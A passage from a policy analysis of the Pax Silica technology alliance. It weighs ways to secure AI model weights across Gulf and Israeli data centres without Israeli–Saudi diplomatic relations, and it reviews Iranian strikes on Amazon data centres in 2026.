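ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay from a Washington think tank, describes the founding declaration and the bilateral agreements around it as a "hub-and-spoke model", in which each partner deals with Washington and not directly with the other partners. ORF America sees this as an advantage because the United States can use what each country does best, whether refining minerals, making chips or providing cybersecurity.

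This approach suits supply chains better than it suits protecting AI model weights. Australia can mine more lithium without agreeing on anything with Singapore. But if an American company stores the same model in Abu Dhabi and Tel Aviv, a thief needs to succeed at only one site and will choose the less protected one. Strict terms for the UAE would then do little to protect that model unless Israel had similar ones. The working groups would let the partners write common terms, which the separate American arrangements do not allow.

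Washington still seems to do its detailed security work with one partner at a time. When The National (2026) questioned Helberg in connection with Pax Silica, he pointed to the AI Acceleration Partnership, the bilateral framework with the UAE, and said current events had made its work "even more meaningful". G42's audits and monitoring system are also part of this bilateral work, and Pax Silica does not appear to have adopted either as a model for other members.

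Other political groups have written standards. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the next year the task force published forty recommendations that governments could put into law. Its members examine one another, and it publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses. The UAE was on that list from 2022 to 2024 and tightened its enforcement to get off it. The recommendations are not a treaty, but the method worked because banks are wary of customers in listed countries.

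The Pax Silica group on security could start with a few measures for data centres that hold valuable model weights, such as owner-held encryption keys, a hardware cap on outgoing data and two-person access. Approved auditors could test the sites and tell all the members which had passed. Enforcement would have to come mainly from Washington, because American companies supply the chips. BIS could, for example, require G42 to pass before extending the company's approval beyond 6 April 2027. That date is less than five months after the San Francisco signing, which gives ten governments very little time to agree on technical rules, and they do not appear to have published a timetable.

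A common standard could also be weaker than a bilateral one. Ten governments would have to accept it, including some that are building data centres and others that mainly supply parts. The simplest compromise would be to require only what every member already does. The United States could avoid this by treating the group's standard as a minimum and adding conditions for sites that hold the most capable models.

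### Money and Congress

The group's best-known funding is still a proposal. On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to work with Congress to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. It also hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds, which could give the Emirati and Qatari funds a role. Bureaucracy Times could not determine from public records how much Congress had appropriated, or how much the department had committed or spent.

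A second project would check cargo. In June the State Department announced $50 million in foreign assistance and a platform called Pax Pass, meant to speed the movement of valuable AI supply-chain products, according to IANS. In August it invited applications to build a "Silicon Highway", starting in Panama, for up to $50 million, which may be the same money. The system would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to estimate their risk and clear qualifying cargo faster. Applicants had eight days to apply. The official listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times thinks this discrepancy needs explaining but does not treat it as proof that the money was missing. By 17 November it had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the contract.

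The Silicon Highway could help against diversion if the State Department extended it to a transit hub such as Dubai. An official there could compare a crate of chips with its export record and notice if someone had changed the destination. Like the UAE's existing customs controls, the system would not detect remote access or copied weights. None of the announced money appears to be for inspecting data centres or testing their security, which would cost much less than mines and factories. The proposed fund is about a tenth of the cash Aramco is putting into Humain during 2026.

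The clearest sign of interest from Congress is the Senate Appropriations Committee's call for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica, made in the statement explaining its spending bill for the 2027 financial year. Bureaucracy Times notes that this is committee material, not an enacted reporting requirement. Congress could use such a strategy to ask for a security standard with a deadline, but a strategy about supply chains in general could leave out data centres.

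### China's objections and the replies

The Chinese government objected the day after the signing. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive "small circles", 金融界 reports. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of customers and practical uses for their technology. It also argued that a few countries could not define the rules of AI for everyone.

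The accusation of a blockade does not fit the declaration very well. Bureaucracy Times notes that the text does not name China, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The accusation fits American export controls much better, including the rule on remote access that BIS issued four days after the signing and could have issued without the declaration.

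The economic objection is more reasonable. A government that gives up the cheapest supplier usually pays more, and companies that cannot sell to China lose a very large market. The signatories have accepted some of this cost in exchange for more reliable supplies. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely China is to cut off their supplies or obtain the technology, and the Chinese commentary does not discuss either risk.

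Neither the United States nor Israel appears to have replied directly to the November criticism. LatestLY's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* quotes the American answer, from the group's launch in December 2025, to the general charge: Pax Silica was a "positive-sum partnership" and "not about isolating others". Israeli officials made a similar point when they spoke of building sovereignty through alliances, but they were welcoming the declaration, not answering Beijing. The American reply is hard to reconcile with the demand that critical technology stay with trusted partners, since that demand is meant to keep it from everyone else. A better defence would be that any country may refuse to share technology that could help a military rival.

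Besides China's opposition, the group has faced protests by tens of thousands of people in the Philippines over a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. Public protest is much less likely to stop a project in the UAE, so the terms there depend mostly on what the US and UAE governments and their companies want.

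### Saudi Arabia's absence

Saudi Arabia did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. Neither Washington nor Riyadh appears to have said publicly whether the United States has invited the kingdom to join Pax Silica, or whether the kingdom has applied or refused. Opening a Saudi technology conference in Hong Kong in July 2026, the Saudi technology minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, described the kingdom as connecting AI ecosystems in East and West (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia connects AI ecosystems between East and West, says minister*, 2026). A government with that ambition might hesitate to join a group that Beijing considers hostile. But the UAE and Qatar signed even though both do a great deal of business with China and Qatar has no diplomatic relations with Israel, so neither business with China nor the lack of relations with Israel is enough to explain the Saudi position.

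Washington could still apply a Pax Silica standard in Saudi Arabia, despite the kingdom's absence from the group, if BIS copied the group's measures into Humain's chip licences. The standard might then bind Humain more firmly than it bound the members, because BIS could refuse the next shipment if the company failed an audit. But Riyadh would have no part in writing the rules. Saudi officials might accept them more willingly if they could negotiate them, and they know better than the group's members which measures would conflict with Saudi law.

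The United States, the UAE, Israel and Saudi Arabia do not appear to have announced any four-way dialogue on AI security. American officials can discuss a common standard with Emirati and Israeli officials in the Pax Silica working groups, but they would have to raise it with Saudi officials separately, most likely through the Strategic AI Partnership or Humain's next licence application.

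## Whether cooperation needs Israeli–Saudi diplomatic relations

Saudi Arabia and Israel have no diplomatic relations, and normalisation does not look close. That rules out some cooperation on AI security, mainly Saudi and Israeli officials inspecting each other's data centres or exchanging secrets directly. But data centres in both countries could still meet the same American standard.

### Where normalisation stands in December 2026

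Saudi Arabia's condition for diplomatic relations with Israel is a path to a Palestinian state. Willemyns (2026), in *What's Standing in the Way of Saudi Arabia Joining the Abraham Accords?*, calls this demand the main obstacle. He reports that neither Benjamin Netanyahu nor his rival Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, has been willing to commit to one. On 1 December a Saudi envoy, Manal Radwan, told a meeting in The Hague that only a Palestinian state could bring lasting security, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Five Priorities at Two-State Solution Alliance Meeting* (2026).

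President Trump has tried to use a nuclear agreement to press Saudi Arabia into diplomatic relations with Israel. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced a 30-year agreement for American companies to develop the kingdom's civilian nuclear programme. The next day Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords. Members of Congress had criticised the agreement for not banning uranium enrichment or the reprocessing of spent fuel, either of which can lead to a weapon. Al-Monitor's *Trump says Saudi nuclear deal 'totally subject' to Israel normalization* (2026) suggests he may have been trying to soften their criticism. He sent the agreement to Congress in August but still insisted that it would take effect only after normalisation, according to Arab News' *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026). Saudi Arabia does not appear to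 have accepted the condition.

Anonymous Saudi sources have repeatedly ruled out normalisation under Netanyahu. In August 2026 a source close to the royal house told Israel's Channel 12 that it could come only after his government left office (NEWSru.co.il, *Представитель Саудовской Аравии*, 2026). A source told the Israeli broadcaster KAN much the same in November, adding that Riyadh objected to Netanyahu's policy and did not care who was prime minister (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel-Saudi Arabia normalization cannot happen under Benjamin Netanyahu, source says*). Such sources may speak for only part of the Saudi leadership, or may want to influence Israeli politics. But the kingdom has been just as critical in public, joining Turkey, Egypt and Pakistan on 25 October in calling Israel "the fundamental source of instability in the region and beyond".

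Israel voted two days later, and neither Netanyahu's camp nor Eisenkot's won a majority in the 120-seat parliament, the Knesset. President Isaac Herzog asked Eisenkot to form a government after 67 lawmakers recommended him (Azulay, 2026, *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government*). Netanyahu proposed a unity government in which the two men would take turns as prime minister, but talks on this had reached an impasse by 30 November (AFP, 2026, *Eisenkot says unity talks with Netanyahu’s party reached ‘impasse’*).

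Late on 6 December, shortly before his deadline, Eisenkot told Herzog that he had formed a government but gave no details, according to ABC News' *Israeli opposition leader Eisenkot says he's formed new government* (2026). Lubell's *Israel's Eisenkot faces deadline in bid to end Netanyahu era* (2026) explains that his core partners hold just 47 seats, but that he needs only more votes for his government than against it. That afternoon he had not yet reached a deal with United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party with seven seats. The predominantly Arab Joint List had promised to abstain, and some of its members were ready to vote for him, according to Israel National News' *Eisenkot weighs mandate extension as haredi talks remain unresolved* (2026). The Knesset still had to hold a confidence vote, and its speaker must schedule the sitting within seven days of notifying members, according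 to Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov’t* (2026). Eisenkot has said he is prepared to return to elections if he fails.

Even if Eisenkot wins the vote and replaces the prime minister whom the Saudi sources object to, Israel may keep the policy they object to. His bloc includes both left and right, and he may also depend on ultra-Orthodox and Arab lawmakers, so his government would find it hard to agree to promise Palestinian statehood. American officials planning security terms for 2027 should assume that Israel and Saudi Arabia will still have no diplomatic relations when G42's approval expires in April.

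### What Saudi Arabia would gain from normalisation

*Time for Saudi Clarity on Normalization with Israel*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Hassan and Leber, 2026), argues that American pressure may no longer be enough to get Saudi Arabia to normalize relations with Israel. Official Saudi policy is the Arab Peace Initiative of 2002, which offered Israel normal relations with the Arab world in return for Palestinian statehood and a just settlement for refugees. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman kept supporting the initiative in public while privately considering a deal that offered the Palestinians less. This ambiguity helped him, because successive American administrations offered the kingdom benefits to win it over.

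Hassan and Leber argue that pursuing Israeli–Saudi diplomatic relations is no longer useful. Devastation in Gaza and Lebanon has angered Saudis, and the crown prince has called Israel's campaign in Gaza a genocide. Israel's years of hostility towards its neighbours have also made ties with it look less valuable. The kingdom has already secured large economic and security benefits from Washington without recognising Israel. The AI partnership of November 2025 and Humain's chip licences fit this pattern.

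Supporters of normalisation reply that Riyadh will settle for less than a Palestinian state, or that it needs Israeli help against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's Saudi-Israel push faces realities of Yemen, elections* says Houthi attacks have put real pressure on the kingdom, but still counts Saudi public opinion and the demand for statehood as obstacles. Hassan and Leber think these supporters misread new Saudi red lines, and that the crown prince may now value Palestinian statehood for its own sake.

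That last claim is hard to verify, and the paper is partly advocacy. It calls on Riyadh to announce that Israel must first end its occupation of the Palestinian territories, which would be unnecessary if the kingdom had already said so plainly. The nuclear agreement is better evidence. Saudi Arabia had signed a deal it badly wanted, and the deal would take effect only if it recognised Israel, but more than four months later it has not done so.

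Cooperation on AI security is very unlikely to change Saudi Arabia's decision about diplomatic relations with Israel. It offers Saudi Arabia much less than a nuclear programme would, and Saudi companies can already buy a good deal of Israeli-designed security technology from its American owners.

### The argument that a shared standard needs recognition

Someone who thinks the lack of relations blocks a shared security standard could argue as follows.

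1. Countries that share a standard must exchange threat reports and inspection results.
2. Governments exchange such material only under agreements that protect secrets.
3. Israel and Saudi Arabia cannot make such an agreement without diplomatic relations.
4. So they cannot share a standard until they have relations.

Saudi Arabia and Israel may not need to exchange inspection results, because a third party can do the checking. An American auditor could test a data centre in Riyadh and another in Tel Aviv against the same security requirements and announce only which had passed, so the Saudi government would not see the faults found at the Israeli site.

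Governments already do something similar for computer products. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, they accept security certificates issued by approved bodies in other member countries. Israel is a member, and so are Malaysia and Pakistan, which do not recognise Israel. An Israeli agency can rely on a Malaysian certificate without contacting the Malaysian government. However, the arrangement covers only fairly modest levels of testing, and a data centre, unlike a product, changes after it is tested, so its certificate would need frequent renewal and surprise visits.

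Threat reports matter more, because attackers find new methods and a standard that nobody updates soon goes out of date. A site that meets every requirement can still become open to attack when someone discovers a new flaw. A shared standard could begin without any exchange of threat reports, but it would not protect model weights for long.

Governments usually want a formal agreement before they hand over secrets. These agreements oblige the recipient to guard the material, limit who may read it and ask permission before passing it on. But two governments without such an agreement can still share secrets through a third. Japan and South Korea were about to sign an intelligence agreement in 2012 when a public outcry made Seoul call off the ceremony. In December 2014 they joined the United States in an arrangement to share intelligence on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. Seoul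 could send secrets to Washington, which could forward them to Tokyo with Seoul's consent, under the agreements Washington already had with each. Japan and South Korea did not sign their own agreement until November 2016.

Japan and South Korea had diplomatic relations from 1965, but domestic politics prevented a direct agreement. Their case shows that countries in that position can share secrets through Washington. Defenders can also use a great deal of information that is not secret, such as the network address an attacker used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

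Two states can make an agreement without diplomatic relations. In October 2022 Israel and Lebanon, which were formally at war, settled their maritime boundary through American mediation. Each government exchanged letters with Washington, so neither had to sign a document with the other. Protecting secrets is much harder to agree on than a boundary, however. Once both sides have accepted a line on a map, they need little further contact, whereas governments that exchange secrets normally check how the other stores them and who has clearance to read them. Saudi Arabia is unlikely to agree to such checks with Israel before normalisation, which probably rules out a direct secrecy agreement until then. Cooperation still does not necessarily require diplomatic relations, because an intermediary can handle much of it.

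### Qatar has signed alongside Israel

Qatar has no diplomatic relations with Israel either. It let Israel run a trade office in Doha from 1996 but closed it in 2009 over a war in Gaza. On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft struck Doha to try to kill leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel in October 2023. The strike killed a Qatari security officer. Four months later Qatar joined Pax Silica, of which Israel was a founding member, and in November 2026 both governments signed the San Francisco Declaration.

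Qatar signed the declaration of an American-led technology group that includes Israel, even though it does not recognize Israel and Israel had attacked its capital. Recognition is therefore not a condition for joining the group. But the declaration does not require Qatar to tell Israel anything, so the signature is weak evidence that countries without diplomatic relations would share threat reports.

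On 29 September 2025, after the strike, Netanyahu apologised to Qatar's prime minister in a telephone call that Trump arranged from the White House. Israel and Qatar have no diplomatic relations, but according to the White House, both leaders accepted Trump's proposal for a three-way mechanism with the United States to improve communication and deal with threats.

Saudi Arabia might still find such a channel harder to accept than Qatar did. Qatar had hosted Israeli negotiators for years as a mediator between Israel and Hamas, and its public was used to such contacts. The Saudi king's title is Custodian of the Two Holy Mosques, and Saudi recognition of Israel would encourage other Muslim countries to follow, so people attach more significance to anything Saudi Arabia does with Israel.

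### Air defence through US Central Command

The closest precedent for sharing information between Israel and Saudi Arabia is in air defence. In September 2021 US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, took over responsibility for Israel from the European headquarters, so the same American planners now worked with both Israeli and Arab officers. In March 2022 senior officers from Israel, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and other Arab states met in Egypt. The Wall Street Journal reported that they agreed in principle to notify one another quickly of airborne threats, at first by telephone and computer.

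On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. According to the same newspaper, radars in Gulf countries tracked them and fed the data to an American operations centre in Qatar, which passed it to fighter aircraft, warships and Israel's missile defences. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had also given Washington intelligence about the coming attack. Saudi sources later denied that the kingdom had helped to intercept the drones and missiles.

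Citing leaked US military documents, The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the network had become more regular. Six of seven partner states could see part of the US military's view of the region's airspace, and two supplied their own radar data.

So information from an Arab state that does not recognise Israel can reach Israeli defenders within minutes if the United States relays it. The comparison with AI security is imperfect. A radar track gives the position and speed of an Iranian missile, is useless an hour later, and reveals little about the country that supplied it except what its radar can see. A report of a break-in at a data centre describes the victim's own weaknesses, which may last for months.

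Secrecy is also easier in air defence, where Saudi Arabia could help while denying it. A company that meets a security standard wants its customers to know, so Riyadh would have to accept some publicity for a scheme that also covers Israeli sites. American officials could make that publicity easier to accept by issuing certificates in the name of the United States and keeping a separate list for each country.

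The network also gave Qatar no useful warning when Israel attacked it on 9 September 2025. American commanders explained that their sensors had been watching Iran and other places from which they expected an attack. Partners who share information through Washington can expect help against a common enemy, but not necessarily against each other.

### What recognition has added for the UAE and Israel

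The UAE's cooperation with Israel on cybersecurity shows what Saudi Arabia would miss without diplomatic relations. The UAE and Israel signed the Abraham Accords in September 2020, and within days their cyber chiefs appeared together at an online conference. In January 2023, American, Israeli, Emirati, Bahraini and Moroccan officials met in Tel Aviv and announced that they would extend the accords to cybersecurity by sharing threat information and holding joint exercises.

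That June, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the Emirati government's head of cybersecurity, presented a joint platform called Crystal Ball at another conference in Tel Aviv. It lets governments exchange intelligence on hackers. Microsoft, the Israeli arms company Rafael and the Emirati security company CPX were to help build it. In November 2023 the White House listed Crystal Ball among the platforms that the about fifty members of an American-led initiative against ransomware would use to share technical signs of an attack.

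The UAE's recognition of Israel let officials from the two countries work together openly, though Israeli companies had already sold security technology in the Gulf for years. An Emirati analyst who does not understand an Israeli warning can call the person who wrote it, and the two can rehearse for emergencies. Emirati and Israeli companies can sign enforceable contracts. Neither government has published how many warnings they exchange or how many attacks these have stopped, so the practical benefit may be smaller than the announcements suggest.

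### Three ways to organise cooperation

The United States could continue to negotiate security terms with each partner in separate bilateral agreements. Neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel would then need to accept anything the other had agreed to, which makes this the easiest option politically. But the two countries might use different measures, report different kinds of incidents and keep their records in different forms, so American officials would have to convert one country's warnings before the other could use them.

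A hub-and-spoke arrangement with one American standard would keep Washington in the middle but give every partner the same terms. Data centres in Riyadh, Abu Dhabi and Tel Aviv would install the same protections, use the same approved auditors and report incidents on the same form. Centring the arrangement on the United States would help Israel and Saudi Arabia, because each could tell its public that it was dealing only with Washington, although ORF America notes that critics fault Pax Silica for being centred this way. The partners would, however, depend on American officials, who would write the rules and decide which warnings to forward.

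A joint body would have its own staff, drawn from all the member countries, and would write the standard, send inspectors and distribute warnings. Even this would not strictly require Saudi Arabia and Israel to recognise each other. Both belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose international staff inspect nuclear sites and keep the findings confidential. Governments can refuse particular inspectors, and under the same rule Riyadh would not have to admit an Israeli. But the agency has about 180 members, and nobody takes membership as a gesture towards Israel. Joining a body with four members would look much more like one, because Saudi and Israeli officials would sit together on its small committees.

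Pax Silica might grow into something between a hub and a joint body. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg described plans for working groups that would draw on each partner's expertise. Israel would be a natural leader on cybersecurity, but its leadership could make it harder for Saudi Arabia to adopt the results. Riyadh would probably find it easier to accept the same text from an American agency.

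### A warning from Riyadh to Tel Aviv

Suppose engineers at a data centre in Riyadh discover at nine o'clock on a Sunday morning that an attacker has broken into their systems. The attacker used a previously unknown flaw in the software that lets administrators restart servers remotely. A data centre in Tel Aviv runs the same software, and the same attacker broke in there that morning, but nobody has noticed. Each site holds a model with one terabyte of weights and limits outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day.

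The engineers in Riyadh know which product and version has the flaw, how the attacker got in and which network addresses the attacker used. Engineers in Tel Aviv urgently need those technical facts. The Riyadh engineers also know which customer was the target, what the attacker took and how long their own staff failed to notice, all of which Saudi officials would want to hide from Israel.

Under separate bilateral agreements, the company might take a day to tell the Saudi cybersecurity authority, which might take two more days to decide to tell the Americans. If a chip licence requires a report, the company would also inform BIS, but BIS has no obvious duty to warn data centres in other countries. American officials would then need Riyadh's permission to tell Israel. Getting it might take four days, rewriting the report might take another, and Israeli officials might need one more to reach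 the company, so the warning would arrive after nine days.

Under a single American standard, Saudi Arabia could agree in advance that Washington may forward certain technical facts about an incident to every certified site without naming the victim. The affected company would send these facts directly to an American warning centre within 24 hours, the deadline European Union law sets for a first warning of a serious incident. If the centre needed 12 hours to check the report and remove identifying details, certified sites in Tel Aviv would receive the warning within 36 hours. The centre would have to be open on Sundays, which are working days in Saudi Arabia and Israel but not in Washington.

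A joint body with a duty officer and authority to send warnings automatically might take 26 hours to send one. If its rules required every member's consent, one government could hold the warning back for weeks.

These times are guesses, but they show how much the design can matter. The table's last column gives the share of the model that the attacker could copy in Tel Aviv before the warning came, if they used the whole daily allowance unnoticed.

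| Design | Delay | Detail lost on the way | Who can stop the warning | Share of the weights at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bilateral agreements | 9 days | The victim, the losses and probably some technical facts | Saudi Arabia, then the United States | 90% |
| One American standard, with permission in advance | 36 hours | The victim and the losses | The United States; the Riyadh company could also fail to report | 15% |
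| Joint body with automatic warnings | 26 hours | Little, unless members limit what they report | The Riyadh company, by failing to report | 11% |
| Joint body that needs every member's consent | Possibly no warning | Whatever the most cautious member removes | Any member | Up to 100% |

Most of the delay under the bilateral agreements comes from asking permission during an emergency. American negotiators could remove that delay by writing advance consent into the Saudi and Israeli agreements, even without a full common standard.

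A serious weakness of the hub is that the United States can stop a warning. When American agencies learn of an unknown software flaw, a formal review decides whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for their own spying. They might prefer to keep this one. The US government would face a worse choice if the intruder in Riyadh were working for Israeli intelligence, because an accurate warning could expose an ally's operation and a false one would destroy Saudi trust in the scheme. The standard could reduce both problems by requiring the victim to tell the software's manufacturer at the same time as the American centre. The manufacturer would want to repair the flaw for all its customers, whoever had found it.

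Israel, too, would worry about warning Saudi Arabia. If its intelligence services had found the flaw by spying on Iranian hackers, the details might reveal their methods. It might also fear that a Saudi agency would use the flaw to attack Israeli computers before their owners had fixed them. Israel could reduce these risks by only telling data centres to switch off the affected feature, rather than sending a full technical report, but the data centres could not then check whether the attacker had already got in.

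A company that operates in both countries can sometimes pass security fixes between them without involving either government. Google runs cloud data centres in Dammam and Tel Aviv. If its engineers found a security flaw in one, they could protect the other within hours, subject to any limits in local law or contracts. Humain, the Saudi state company, has no data centre in Israel, so it needs a formal channel for sharing such findings more than Google does.

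Even if the American centre relayed information quickly, engineers in Tel Aviv could not call their counterparts in Riyadh. If they wanted to know whether the attacker came back after the first repair, or which log showed the first sign of trouble, they would have to send the question to the centre and wait, whereas an Israeli company and an Emirati one could settle it in a ten-minute call.

### If Washington made recognition a condition

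The lack of Israeli–Saudi relations could still block a standard if the United States made such relations a condition. Trump made normalisation a condition of the nuclear agreement only after the US and Saudi governments had announced the agreement. He could likewise tell BIS to withhold Humain's next chip licence until Saudi Arabia joined the Abraham Accords. He has not done so, and Humain has obtained a licence and expanded its deal with Nvidia without any Saudi move towards relations with Israel.

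Making Humain's chip licences conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel would probably make the chips less secure. American officials would use up most of their leverage over the licences on that demand, and have little left to obtain a security standard. Riyadh has refused recognition even in exchange for a nuclear programme.

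## War with Iran and rivalry in the Gulf

Since the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran has repeatedly struck American-owned data centres in the Gulf. A security standard for the region therefore has to address the destruction of data centres as well as theft from them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia share an interest in such a standard because of this danger, but they also compete for the customers it would reassure.

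### The attacks on data centres

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a strike nearby. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, this was the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026).

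The strikes interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Some companies recovered quickly by moving their systems elsewhere. The business news service EnterpriseAM got its website back by switching to AWS servers in another country and restoring the missing data by hand.

Amazon's own recovery was much slower. AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres that can take over from one another. The March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Iran hit an AWS site in Bahrain again on 1 April (News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026)). At the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged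 UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed after an alleged Iranian attack on three ships in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 July (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, 2026). Later that month Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that satellite images showed damage at two Amazon sites there. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region was already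 offline, so the July strikes probably interrupted few services.

The Guards also threatened the Stargate UAE campus in a video, Just Security reports. Iran does not appear to have hit it.

The war showed no sign of ending on 5 December, according to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026). The United States and Iran were exchanging strikes less often as they fought for control of the Strait of Hormuz. Qatari and Emirati officials had met Vice President JD Vance two days earlier to try to revive negotiations, and Qatar's prime minister admitted that mediation sometimes reached a stalemate.

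### Why Iran attacked them

Iran's Fars News Agency wrote in March that the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role of data centres in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Kahn reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) that the American military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. But American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on military bases unless they get special permission, and it is doubtful that these sites held any, according to an article in Asia Times (2026). RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they did.

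RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, hurt American technology companies and make ordinary people feel the war's effects. Asia Times offers a simpler explanation, that Iran hit the data centres because they were large, fragile and undefended. In July the Guards gave another reason, describing the attack as retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

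If Iran hits American data centres in retaliation for its own losses, the Gulf states cannot protect the centres by keeping military work out of them. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in December that his country aims only at American bases and that "sometimes maybe one rocket goes out of hand", but the Revolutionary Guards' announcements about Amazon contradict him.

### Keeping weights secret and keeping a service running

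RAND's five security levels concern the confidentiality of model weights, which means keeping them from people who should not have them, rather than availability, which means keeping a system working. A missile that destroys a server also destroys the copy of the weights on it, but does not give anyone the model. A data centre could therefore meet SL4, the level meant to stop most state hacking, and still be put out of service by a missile attack.

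Cloud companies normally keep spare capacity nearby so that services stay available when a site fails. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, for unrelated reasons, two or more would fail together in only about three months out of 10,000. That calculation does not apply when an attacker can hit two zones on the same morning. AWS puts the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other, which is far enough apart to keep one fire from reaching two zones but close enough for one air raid to hit both. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon had designed its regional services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

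An operator who expects air raids will want copies of its data in distant places and a quick way to move data out, and both make the data harder to keep secret. Nobody appears to have reported a theft of model weights from the damaged Amazon sites, so the following problems are risks that a standard should anticipate, not known incidents.

Evacuating a model in an emergency conflicts with limits on outgoing data. Under the earlier example's cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte model would take ten days to transfer. A manager who expected another raid that night would want to lift the cap, but that would also let an intruder already inside the network send out a copy. An American company has the original weights at home, so it can withdraw the decryption key and abandon the Gulf copy. A Gulf company or ministry that trained its own model may have no other copy, so it should send an encrypted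 backup abroad before a crisis.

A foreign copy of the model weights adds more risk if it is ready to run. An encrypted backup is of little use to a thief without the key, but finding chips for it and restarting the service might take days. A standby that can take over within minutes has to hold decrypted weights in working chips, so the second site needs the same defences as the first.

Data-residency rules, which specify the country data must stay in, may be a legal obstacle too. The database company MongoDB advised customers to consider moving to North America, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region, depending on their residency requirements (MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026)). A Gulf government that insists on keeping its data at home may lose it. Saudi Arabia has proposed hosting data embassies for others, but it may now have a greater need for one abroad to hold its own records.

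Keeping a model's decryption key in the United States protects it from the host government but makes the service depend on a connection to the United States. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea, where the Houthis have renewed their threats, and others run through the Strait of Hormuz. If attacks cut that connection, a data centre's servers could not fetch the key after a restart, and the model would stay off even if the building was undamaged. The owner could keep a copy of the key in a third country with a separate connection, but it could then be stolen from there too.

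A strike can also breach the physical barriers around a site while leaving some disks intact. Civil defence crews entered the Amazon site in Bahrain when it caught fire in April. Firefighters cannot wait for clearance and an escort, and bomb-disposal teams and salvage contractors may follow them. Any of these people could take a server for a laboratory to examine.

The danger also makes data centres harder to staff. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that some developers in the Middle East have changed their rules on working in person because of it. With fewer people on site, an operator may lack the second person that a two-person rule requires, or may let more staff control the machines from home. The UAE is especially exposed because it relies on foreigners, and when foreign engineers leave, the operator loses people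 it has already vetted. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce was educated in the country, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and over 90% in Israel.

A standard for the Gulf could specify in advance who may withdraw the keys during an attack and require the operator to account for every disk afterwards. The security terms Washington has published for the region do not cover either point.

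### Hardening, air defence and who pays

Gulf governments and companies have discussed much more protection than they have announced. Fattah and colleagues report that the companies building the Abu Dhabi campus took extra measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting. Besides the smaller, dispersed sites that Reuters described in September, the UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

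Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells walls and blast-proof panels, estimates that they would add about 5 to 7% to the cost of a data centre. They would help against debris and small drones but probably not against a direct hit by a large missile. Much of the essential equipment also stands outside the protected halls. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, pointed out that an attacker can take a data centre fully offline by destroying some of its chillers.

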